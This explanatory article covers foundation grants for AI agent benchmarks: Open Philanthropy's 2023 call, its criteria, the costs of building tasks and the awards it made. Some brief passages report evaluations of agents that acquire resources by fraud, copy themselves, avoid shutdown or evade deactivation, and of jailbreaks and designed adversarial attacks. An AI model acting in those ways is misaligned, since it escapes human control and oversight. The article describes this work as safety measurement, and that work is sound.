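# Philanthropic grants for AI capability and risk benchmarks

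## What is a benchmark grant, and why do foundations make them?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark grant is money that a foundation gives to a university group, a nonprofit or a company to build such a test. In November 2023 the American funder Open Philanthropy publicly called for proposals to build benchmarks for AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It had made $25 million in grants when it closed the call in July 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, which is Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025. In February 2025 another large funder, Schmidt Sciences, announced a $10 million programme on AI testing and safety.

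### Benchmarks, evaluations and agents

People often use "benchmark" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations distinguishes them, defining an evaluation as the whole process of measuring a system, including the benchmark, test conditions, scoring and reporting. The difference matters whenever someone quotes a score. OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems on which models had at first scored under 2%. Open Philanthropy added in a footnote that o3 had used significantly more computing, and that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the problems. These differences make the two scores hard to compare, even though the benchmark was the same.

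The benchmarks mostly test LLM agents. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent combines an LLM with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. In the 2023 request, Open Philanthropy illustrated the difference with identity theft: a chatbot can try to give advice on it, while a capable agent could go through all the steps. Agents are also harder to test. A question-and-answer benchmark needs questions and an answer key, but a benchmark for agents needs a place for them to act, such as a website, a server or a folder of company files, and a way to check what they did there.

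A capability benchmark measures how well a system performs some kind of task. WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, contains 812 errands on websites, such as finding the cafe nearest a university library or cancelling an order by its number. A risk benchmark measures abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm. Cybench, for example, tests computer security skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. The hardest exercises take people days. The two kinds of benchmark overlap, since an agent that repairs software well has some of the skill needed to attack it. A high score on a risk benchmark does not prove that a system is dangerous. Open Philanthropy noted that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic ability and does not directly test whether an agent can discover "zero-day"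 flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about.

Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of unpublished PhD-level science questions, the best AI score before o3 was 56%. o3 scored 87.7%, while PhD-holding experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A later model can gain at most about 12 points, however much better it is. Measuring further progress requires harder tasks, which cost more.

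### What a hard benchmark costs

The first cost is the time of the people who write the tasks. Xu and colleagues spent 3,000 person-hours on the 175 tasks of TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents do office work. That is about 17 hours a task, according to *AgentSynth* (2025), compared with 4.4 hours for OSWorld, a set of 412 shorter tasks on a desktop computer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, took at least 1,000 hours to build, including its 130 tasks and the scripts that grade them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports that each task in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, took over 40 hours of software maintainers' time.

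*AgentSynth* prices these hours at $2 to $25 each, so a task in TheAgentCompany costs between $34 and $425. Hard benchmarks need higher-paid people. *APEX-Agents* (2026) used 256 experts with an average of 12.9 years of experience, including former investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, recruited through Mercor's talent marketplace. At an assumed $100 an hour, a hundred tasks of 40 hours each would cost $400,000 before testing any models. Software can write tasks for far less, and *AgentSynth* reports a cost of about ten cents a task. But such methods are newer than the first round of grants, and a ten-cent task is unlikely to resemble a day of an expert's work.

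A score of 40% also means little unless readers know how people do on the same tasks, so many teams pay for a human baseline, in which skilled people attempt the tasks while researchers time them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses baselines to express a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one coauthor wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines, and more on bounties and infrastructure. The coauthor added that good tasks were so expensive that the team made as few as it could while keeping error bars acceptable. Statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes roughly four times as many tasks.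 An analysis that uses 32 of METR's 170 tasks has error bars about √(170/32) ≈ 2.3 times as wide as one that uses them all.

Teams that collect few human baselines have to rely on the task writers' estimates of how long tasks take. For *APEX-Agents*, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks redid 96 of them, a fifth of the set. They found minor faults in 10% of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimated 1.70. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged suite, and relied on estimates for the rest.

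Computing and model access cost money each time someone runs the test. Developers charge for use of their models through an API, which lets one program call another, and an agent may call the model many times in a single task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages under $2 an attempt, but some cases are expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of a frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829.

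Benchmarks also need ongoing upkeep. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubling the number of very long ones, and was still adding tasks to make its estimates more precise and avoid saturation.

A grant usually covers task writing, computing and access fees. In its 2023 request, Open Philanthropy offered $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years, including API credits and other computing. Each team had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy did not require human baselines, and in 2025 it listed suitable comparison baselines as a bonus, so whether a grant covered them depended on each team's agreed budget. Such grants are least suited to upkeep, because a benchmark may need new tasks long after a two-year project has ended, and the team then has to find another grant or another source of money.

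Grants also cover only part of a university's running costs. Under Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, a university may add at most 10% to a project's direct costs for general administration, so at least $100 of a $110 grant pays for the project's direct costs. For other organisations the limit is typically 15%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*.

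### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, and the foundation Good Ventures, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, created Good Ventures in 2011 (Coefficient Giving, *Cari Tuna*). Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's employees found, judged and recommended the grants, and for most of its history the organisation worked mainly for the couple. Open Philanthropy made its first grants on AI safety in 2015.

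Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, gives several reasons for the change. Outsiders treated the organisation as another name for Good Ventures, although it had begun to advise other donors, and they often confused it with better-known bodies. "Open" also no longer fit, because the staff had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert in the early years but stopped as the organisation grew. "Coefficient" refers to the number that multiplies a quantity in algebra. With the new name, the organisation turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join. It directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Little of this may have reached AI work, since The Chronicle of Philanthropy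 reported that the outside money had gone mostly to global health.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to speed up scientific research. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) named the first 27 projects of its AI Safety Science programme. The programme's support includes computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and model access from OpenAI. The programme focuses more on evaluation science, which is research on how to measure AI systems soundly, than on building any one test.

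### From the call to the payment

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves rather than through open calls. In the 2025 call, applicants first filled out an expression of interest form, and Open Philanthropy advised them to spend no more than an hour on it. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks, in most cases without feedback. Successful applicants then usually wrote a full proposal, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours. They could expect an answer within another three weeks.

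Next, a staff member called the grant investigator discusses with the applicant what the work is, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the team would do with a smaller or larger sum. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who often decide within one or two weeks.

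After they approve a grant, the company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally recommends it to another body for payment, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body makes its own legal checks before it sends the money. The checks seldom change the outcome, since over 99.5% of the grants that reached conditional approval have received funding. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. In total, an American university team would wait between four and six and a half months from submitting its first form to receiving the money. After payment the investigator usually checks in every six months or so, and Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default.

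The type of grant determines how a team may use the money. A restricted grant can be spent only on a named project. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a critical forum post, quotes the notice of one, in which Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of LLM agents in software engineering, under Karthik Narasimhan. A team with restricted money left over has to return it or request an extension. Open Philanthropy offered companies only restricted grants in its 2023 call. The North Carolina Community Foundation's *What do we mean by general operating support?* defines general support as money that is not tied to any purpose or programme and that the organisation spends where the need is greatest. General support suits independent evaluation groups, which test AI developers' systems from outside, because they have to pay salaries between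 projects and maintain old benchmarks. It can also make a group depend on the funder for its survival.

### Why foundations pay

Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 call at Open Philanthropy, started from a disagreement among experts, which she described in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). Some expected AI systems to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought that the abilities of language models had been overstated and that progress would soon run into fundamental limits. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, had claimed that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. A companion call for forecasts and field studies of AI's effects rested on the same concern. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that the right policy on safety depends crucially on what these systems will be able to do in the near term. The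 companion call closed after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy thought existing tests could not settle the matter because most of them posed self-contained questions or simple errands. An agent could complete every WebArena task without showing whether it could do an accountant's job. The 2023 request cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought specialists and forecasters together to debate catastrophic risks. The worried and sceptical experts made the same forecasts for two well-known benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, but still disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would move a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who was worried. This is a demanding standard, and a benchmark can meet it only if both groups accept beforehand that its tasks represent the real-world abilities in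 question.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy also saw benchmarks as a way to support AI companies' safety commitments. Sixteen companies had signed such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and some developers had promised to take specific steps, such as pausing training, if their models crossed set thresholds of ability. Developers can keep these promises only if someone can measure those abilities.

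Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, justifies charitable funding by arguing that competition rewards companies at once for more capable systems, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Tuna makes a similar case in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, where she names evaluations of cyberattack and biological research as things her money can support. Michael Belinsky, who leads the programme at Schmidt Sciences, says philanthropy, commercial laboratories and government all underfund the science of AI safety. These donors are explaining their own giving, and their arguments apply better to risk benchmarks than to capability benchmarks. Companies have commercial reasons to measure how well agents do a banker's or a lawyer's work, as *APEX-Agents* does with 256 experts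 from a commercial marketplace.

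## What did Open Philanthropy ask for in 2023?

Open Philanthropy's first call covered capability benchmarks and risk benchmarks on the same terms. Cotra announced it on 10 November 2023 as an offer to fund tests of how close LLM agents could get to performing consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to be able to extrapolate from the scores whether and when agents would be able to:

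- replace or outperform people in professions that account for a large share of the labour market;
- steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people, spread technologies such as bioweapons or cause other large-scale destruction, if that were the aim;
- greatly speed up research and development, especially on AI itself, by automating steps that had been bottlenecks.

The list reflects the policy stakes. Open Philanthropy wrote in a footnote that very strict controls, up to a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced models, could be warranted if agents were soon to outperform people across the board. The same controls would be a huge overreach if the dangers were science fiction.

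Open Philanthropy expected its grants of $0.3 million to $3 million to go mostly to teams of one to ten people. Anyone could apply, including academics, nonprofits, companies and individuals. The money could pay for computing, API fees, staff, office space and contractors to write or label data. Anthropic agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released Claude model. OpenAI agreed only to consider raising usage limits or giving access to nonstandard versions of its models, so applicants still had to budget for its fees. METR could not apply because Cotra was married to the founder of the organisation it grew out of. From April 2024, initial submissions could be at most 300 words.

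Open Philanthropy gave priority to what it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale of performance.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how closely a measurement reflects the thing its makers want to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers often cannot observe the thing itself. Open Philanthropy gave the example of an interviewer who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Some unhappy people will give a high answer because a low one would embarrass them, and some contented people may give a low one. Benchmark scores can be wrong in the same ways. An agent that cannot do the job may score high because the answers were in its training data, and one that can may score low because a faulty grading script rejects good work.

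Open Philanthropy wanted to measure something unusual, the impact that LLM agents would have on the real world in the near future. This is closer to an economic forecast than to a measure of a model's abilities. An agent might do an accountant's work perfectly and still change little if clients insist that a person take responsibility for the accounts. The slides for a webinar on 29 November, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (an RFP is a request for proposals), contain a more modest definition, under which a benchmark should measure the skill it is meant to measure, though a benchmark can do that well and still be a poor guide to impact.

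Open Philanthropy favoured tasks that people do in a real profession or to cause real harm, such as identity theft. Teams could simulate parts of the agent's surroundings for safety or convenience, but were more likely to win a grant if the simulation stayed close to reality. The surroundings could include people. One hypothetical task was to prepare a nice dinner for four, one of them a vegetarian, by ordering the ingredients online and hiring a kitchen helper. Tests set in video games or board games had to meet a higher standard. Nobody knows how much real-world impact to expect from an agent that plays chess at a given level, and Open Philanthropy expected sceptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions from the same result.

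Few benchmarks of the time had tasks of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but even twice the share of complete tasks would be low.

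Psychologists support claims of validity partly by checking whether a measure correlates with other measures as theory predicts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for doing the same with LLMs; a nomological network is the web of relations that the theory predicts. For an accounting benchmark, the theory might predict that agents with higher scores need fewer corrections when firms use them. Open Philanthropy did not list this kind of evidence among its criteria and relied mainly on the tasks looking like real work.

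### Consequential tasks

Realistic tasks can be trivial, such as canceling an order given its number, so Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks in each set to be ones that a wide range of researchers would regard as important. If an agent could do them, those researchers should expect massive economic effects, or massive risks if someone misused the agent or it pursued the wrong goals. The most extreme example came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had proposed telling an AI system to make a million dollars.

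Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's published rules for testing and securing its models, was a less ambitious example. Anthropic planned to test whether a model could gather resources (for instance through fraud), find its way around computer systems and avoid being shut down, using tasks that an expert in the field could complete in roughly two to eight hours. Open Philanthropy set a similar threshold. It wanted each set of tasks to include at least one that would take a typical expert in a fairly common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. It expected most tasks in a set to be shorter, and it left open funding sets below the threshold, depending on the proposals it received.

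The number of hours a task takes an expert is an imperfect measure of how much it matters that an AI agent can do it. Composing a good cryptic crossword takes hours, but an agent that could do it would put few people out of work, which is presumably why the threshold also mentions the profession. The measure is even weaker for harmful tasks, because a short task can do a lot of harm when repeated many times. A skilled fraudster may need only minutes to write one convincing phishing email, but an agent could write a different one for each of a million people.

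### A continuous scale

Open Philanthropy preferred benchmarks on which scores would rise fairly steadily as models and agent programs improved, because if every task takes an expert several hours, agents may all score zero until one suddenly scores above zero without warning. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (2024) explains that benchmarks inform us about future impact mainly through extrapolation, which needs scores that move somewhat smoothly as new models come out, ideally over many releases.

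Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how to achieve this. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, and it could not rule out similar jumps in the future. But it offered several suggestions.

One of Open Philanthropy's requests was for benchmarks that give partial credit. Kinniment and colleagues had studied in 2023 whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves, and had marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or incomplete. Open Philanthropy thought finer grading was possible because agents took hundreds of actions on the harder tasks. Experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came to finishing. A person could help whenever the agent got stuck, and the score would depend on how often it needed help. A team could also start the agent on a half-finished task and record whether it completed the rest.

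Another was to include tasks at many levels of difficulty. The easy ones could be pieces of the hard ones. For example, a phishing attack includes researching the target online, writing the email and copying a university's login page. Teams could also grade tasks by how long they take a person, so that a set whose hardest task takes an expert five hours would also contain many shorter ones. The webinar slides give example ranges for several fields. Hacking tasks could run from SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, to finding zero-day flaws, and mathematics tasks could run from existing competition problems to results publishable in a journal.

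Some tasks also have a natural measure of performance. In most MLAgentBench tasks, for example, an agent tries to improve a small machine-learning model or other software. The improvement often has no obvious limit, so a better agent can keep scoring higher.

### What applicants could give up, and what they could not propose

Open Philanthropy expected the three Cs to conflict with other useful properties, and told applicants which of those properties to sacrifice. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. People could grade the work by judgment instead of by an objective measure. The slides give call centres as an example of where objective grading might fail, because customers' preferences determine whether an agent has surpassed the staff. Results did not have to be exactly repeatable, for instance because a task might involve dealing with people.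 A benchmark could have as few as ten or twenty tasks, compared with WebArena's 812, because highly consequential tasks are hard to write and run in large numbers.

These concessions make scores harder to check. If people grade the work and results vary between runs, another laboratory cannot easily tell whether a different score reflects a better agent, a more lenient grader or luck. Teams can reduce the problem by repeating runs and using several graders, but both cost money.

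Most of the exclusions followed from the purpose of the call. Open Philanthropy would not fund designing better agents and testing them on existing benchmarks, because that would not produce a new test. It excluded question-and-answer tests of an LLM alone because it wanted to know how well an agent could pursue an open-ended objective. Eligibility depended more on the system being tested than on the questions, so a new set of mathematics problems was eligible if the team set its baseline with an agent that could run code.

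Tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests were also ineligible, including tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure how competently agents perform when they do not refuse. Some researchers had objected that vulnerability to jailbreaks was holding back commercial use. Open Philanthropy found this plausible, but wanted to see the weakness show up in real tasks, such as making money in online cryptocurrency trading, where other traders would try to exploit the agent. Measures of an agent's values, ethics or fairness were ineligible because they do not show what it can do. Projects to build useful tools, for example for doctors or translators, were ineligible too. The companion call covered trials, polls and forecasts of AI's wider effects.

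Leaving out refusals makes sense for a warning system, because people may remove a model's safeguards or get around them. It also means that a high score on one of these risk benchmarks shows what an agent could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards, but not how many criminals would get past them.

Open Philanthropy also considered the objection that better tests might speed up dangerous AI, and went ahead after Cotra surveyed AI safety researchers about it.

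### Accounting tasks and web errands

Two invented proposals show how the criteria work. One team proposes 20 accounting tasks that use the files of fictional companies, with four tasks at each of five lengths. The other proposes 800 website tasks that each take a person about three minutes. The accounting team tests two agents. Agent A can do any task that takes an accountant up to an hour, and Agent B can do any task that takes up to eight hours.

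| Accounting task (four of each) | Expert time per task | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile an invoice with its purchase order | 15 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Reconcile a month's bank statement | 1 hour | 4 | 4 |
| List costs incurred but not yet billed | 3 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Close a month's books | 8 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Close a quarter's books | 24 hours | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 tasks | 145 hours in total | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |

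The accounting tasks have stronger construct validity because they come from a real job and involve the kinds of files an accountant would use. The errands are a fair test of using websites but a much weaker guide to economic impact. They are most informative when an agent fails them, since an agent that cannot navigate a shopping site is unlikely to manage accounting software.

The gap in consequence is wider. Closing a quarter's books takes well over the threshold of a few hours, and the occupation that does this work employed close to 1.6 million people in the United States in 2024. All 800 errands together would take a person 40 hours, less time than two quarterly closings.

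The accounting scale does better on continuity. It moves in steps of five points, but it separates Agent A from Agent B and leaves room for a better agent. Each errand moves the score by only an eighth of a point, but the errands are all about equally hard, so a modest improvement could let an agent complete most of them at once. Both agents would then score close to 100%.

The errands are better on every quality Open Philanthropy was willing to give up. A script can check them in seconds, while an accountant who needed an hour to grade each attempt at the 20 accounting tasks would spend 20 hours on every agent. The errands also give more precise scores. If the tasks are a random sample and an agent passes half of them, the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 11 points, with 20 tasks and under 2 points with 800. The 20 accounting tasks can separate an agent that passes 40% from one that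 passes 80%, but not from one that passes 50%.

The accounting proposal is clearly the better one by the 2023 criteria. The errands would still be eligible, because Open Philanthropy named WebArena among its examples, though it warned that the examples would not all make equally strong candidates. One grant under the call, to Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon University, fell somewhere between the two proposals. It was for a benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

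Real accounting benchmarks now exist, and their results show where the criteria are hard to meet. *Finch* (2025) contains 172 finance and accounting workflows drawn from companies' real emails and spreadsheets, with over 700 hours of expert work, or about four hours per workflow. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of them. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) instead had 42 accounting experts help build ten fictional companies, each with its own accounting system and files. The benchmark's 160 tasks cover the bookkeeping for a monthly close. They leave out tax, audit and any task that would require the agent to ask someone a question, which real accountants do constantly. The team also chose tasks on which three leading models had scored low, which makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary month of bookkeeping and probably lowers those models' scores.

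### Can a test be both consequential and continuous?

Partial credit gives a smoother scale, but the points may not mean much. In an example from Benchek and colleagues, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's ledger of costs paid on behalf of clients. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria, or 46%. It checked several balances correctly and found a small labelling mistake, but missed the main error, $23,500 of lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account. It concluded that the general ledger needed no correction, so a firm that relied on its answer would have kept the wrong accounts.

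An agent's average partial credit can be much higher than its chance of finishing a task correctly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake in any step spoils the result, and the agent independently gets each step right with probability *p*. Its average partial credit is *p*, but its chance of finishing the task correctly is *p*²⁰.

| Success per step | Average partial credit | Whole task correct |
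|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, partial credit rises by nine points, while the share of jobs the agent finishes rises from one in eight to four in five. Partial credit alone would hide the change that matters most to an employer. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, which makes the jump less steep, but an agent's economic effect can still appear more suddenly than its partial credit suggests.

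Natural measures have a similar weakness. Suleyman's test has an obvious continuous scale, dollars earned, but an agent could earn the first hundred in ways that reveal little about whether it could run a business.

Open Philanthropy's most convincing suggestion is to include tasks of many lengths. In the accounting example, each task is either right or wrong, so a pass always means a finished piece of work, but the total score still rises gradually as agents manage longer tasks. METR's measure of ability by task length relies on the same idea. The difficulty is cost, since one faulty task distorts the results when there are only four at each length, and the longest tasks are the most expensive to write and grade. A benchmark can therefore be both consequential and continuous, but it probably needs more than 20 tasks.

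### Would a sceptic and an alarmed expert read a score alike?

Open Philanthropy cited forecasts as evidence that harder tests could change minds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the most concerned third of participants and 0.01% among the least concerned third. Both groups had made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so results on those benchmarks could not show which group was right.

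A follow-up project found that the concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about whether ARC Evals (later METR) or a similar project would conclude by 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation without human help. According to Open Philanthropy, the median forecast was 28.3% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group, and the sceptics became more concerned if they supposed that a project would reach this conclusion.

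On these numbers, a yes on such a test would also shift opinion far more than a no. If we treat each median as the probability of a yes when that group's view of AI is correct, then by Bayes' rule a yes multiplies the odds in favour of the concerned view by about 28 (28.3/1), and a no multiplies them by about 0.72 (71.7/99). A sceptic who gives the concerned view a 5% chance would move to about 60% after a yes, while a worried expert who gives it 95% would move only to about 93% after a no. Open Philanthropy wanted low scores to reassure worried people, but a no on this question would hardly do so, because the worried group thought a no more likely.

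The forecasts also concerned an organisation's verdict, whereas a benchmark produces scores that people still have to interpret. Benchek and colleagues report that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average and fully solved 20.1% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. No model solved more than 2.6% of tasks in all eight attempts. A sceptic can fairly cite the 2.6% as evidence that agents are too unreliable to replace bookkeepers, while someone who expects rapid automation can cite the 56.4% and add that the tasks are deliberately hard.

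Open Philanthropy asked for tasks whose importance many researchers would accept. Its criteria did not require teams to get sceptics and worried experts to settle beforehand which figure counts and what level would change their minds, though doing so would make the two groups more likely to agree.

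## Who received the $25 million?

Universities received about two-thirds of the traceable money from the 2023 request, and more of it went to tests of hacking than to any other subject. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish short descriptions of their awards, in which they attribute 21 awards to the request. These awards total $20,502,115, or 82% of the $25 million. The table lists them by size, with a dash where a date is unconfirmed or the funders did not name a lead researcher.

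| Recipient | Lead researcher | Sum | Date of award | What the benchmark was to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | — | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Biology research and development |
| Stanford University | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Cybersecurity |
| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Cyber operations |
| University of Maryland | Yizheng Chen | $1,721,079 | By end of 2024 | Cybersecurity |
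| Center for Open Science | — | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Judging, replicating and conducting scientific research |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Matthew Kenney | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Speeding up AI research |
| Princeton University | Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Software engineering |
| Princeton University | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | — | AI research |
| Friedrich Schiller University Jena | Kevin Jablonka | $828,979 | October 2024 | Working out the structure of organic molecules |
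| University of Illinois | Daniel Kang | $800,000 | January 2024 | Hacking |
| Boston University | Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | $756,396 | July 2024 | Academic machine-learning research |
| UC Berkeley | Koushik Sen | $739,866 | — | Software engineering |
| University of Oxford | Jakob Foerster | $622,167 | — | Replicating papers in computational science and engineering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Graham Neubig | $547,452 | March 2024 | Web-based office work |
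| University of Cambridge | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | $517,693 | July 2024 | Data science |
| Straumli | Paul Bricman | $400,000 | — | Cyberattack |
| Matthew Kenney | Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Probably September 2023 | Speeding up AI research |
| Daniel Kang | Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Hacking |
| ETH Zürich | Florian Tramèr | $130,000 | September 2024 | Breaking published defences of AI models |
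| Forecasting Research Institute | With Jacob Steinhardt's lab | $100,000 | — | Forecasting |
| Harmony Intelligence | — | $54,270 | June 2024 | Making money |

The five largest awards account for more than half of the total, and the median award is about $756,000. No award exceeded Open Philanthropy's maximum of $3 million, but FutureHouse and Liang's group each received within $65,000 of it. Four awards were below the minimum of $0.3 million.

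### The Kenney and Harmony Intelligence awards

Open Philanthropy credits Matthew Kenney's $397,350 award to its November 2023 request, but the award seems to be older. Open Philanthropy described it as a project to test how far agents could speed up AI research. In August 2024 it recommended a larger grant to the Algorithmic Research Group, which Kenney founded, and wrote that this grant followed its "September 2023 support". That almost certainly means Kenney's award, in which case Open Philanthropy made it about two months before announcing the request. It may have backed a project of the kind it was about to ask for and filed it under the request afterwards. The award is under 2% of the total, so its date makes little difference to the accounts.

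Open Philanthropy first listed its award to Harmony Intelligence as $469,625, for a public benchmark of how well agents make money by themselves. The sum is now $54,270. Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* dates the change to June 2025 but gives no reason. Harmony Intelligence may have stopped the project early and returned the unspent money. Of all the awards, this one came closest to Suleyman's million-dollar test.

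### The missing $4.5 million

About $4.5 million of the $25 million remains untraced. Open Philanthropy announced the $25 million in July 2024, before the Harmony Intelligence award was reduced. Counting that award at its original amount narrows the gap to about $4.1 million.

Three other awards fit the subject, but Open Philanthropy did not mention the request in describing them. The largest, $880,000, went to Stanford for a large experiment, led by Tatsunori Hashimoto, on how well agents come up with ideas for machine-learning research. Yale University received $596,200 for a study, led by the political scientist Josh Kalla, of how persuasive LLMs are. The University of California, San Diego, received $470,731 for Benjamin Bergen's work on the same question. In Bergen's project, according to Open Philanthropy, models try to change people's minds, win or break their cooperation in classic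 games, and negotiate over resources while pursuing a hidden goal.

Hashimoto's project would fit the request well. The persuasion studies are a more doubtful fit because they test conversation, and the request excluded tests of LLMs that only produce text. They may have come from the companion request on AI's effects, or from neither request.

Four of the 21 awards, worth $2.3 million together, date from August 2024 or later, after the request closed. Open Philanthropy may have counted three of them in its $25 million because it had already agreed to them. It is very unlikely to have counted Kang's second award, which came nine months after the closing date. The untraced sum could be anywhere from $2.4 million to more than $6 million, depending on whether one counts these four awards and the three doubtful ones. The untraced money may have gone to grants that Open Philanthropy never published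 or that it described without mentioning the request.

### What the money was for

| Subject | Awards | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and attacks on AI models | 7 | $8,330,429 | 41% |
| Research work, mostly in AI | 6 | $5,391,556 | 26% |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | $3,775,229 | 18% |
| Software, office work, data science, forecasting and money-making | 6 | $3,004,901 | 15% |

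Cybersecurity suited the request unusually well because hacking is both a profession and a crime, the tasks range from classroom exercises to work that takes experts days, and a program can often check whether an attack succeeded. Most of the cybersecurity money was for measuring the ability to attack. Liang's group received a grant for a "cybersecurity" benchmark that was meant to test "cyberoffense", according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Open Philanthropy reported that the New York University team was to work on cyber operations with a partner called New Foundry.

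With so many teams working on the same broad skill, some duplication was likely. Duplication can be useful because published exercises can end up in a model's training data, and a second set written by other people helps show whether a high score reflects skill or memorization.

The smallest security award, Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark*, funds a benchmark in which agents design adversarial attacks that get past defences described in academic papers. An adversarial attack is an input made to cause an AI model to fail, such as a slightly altered picture that it mislabels. The request had ruled out tests of whether agents resist such attacks, but this benchmark tests whether they can design them.

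The division between research and biology is partly arbitrary, because FutureHouse's benchmarks were meant to test how well models do biology research. The Jena chemistry award also concerns research skill. If both awards count as research, the category rises to $9.2 million, or 45% of the total, and overtakes cybersecurity. FutureHouse is a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems that can do research with little supervision. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying it to write tests for the kind of system it builds, which gives FutureHouse both relevant expertise and an interest in the results.

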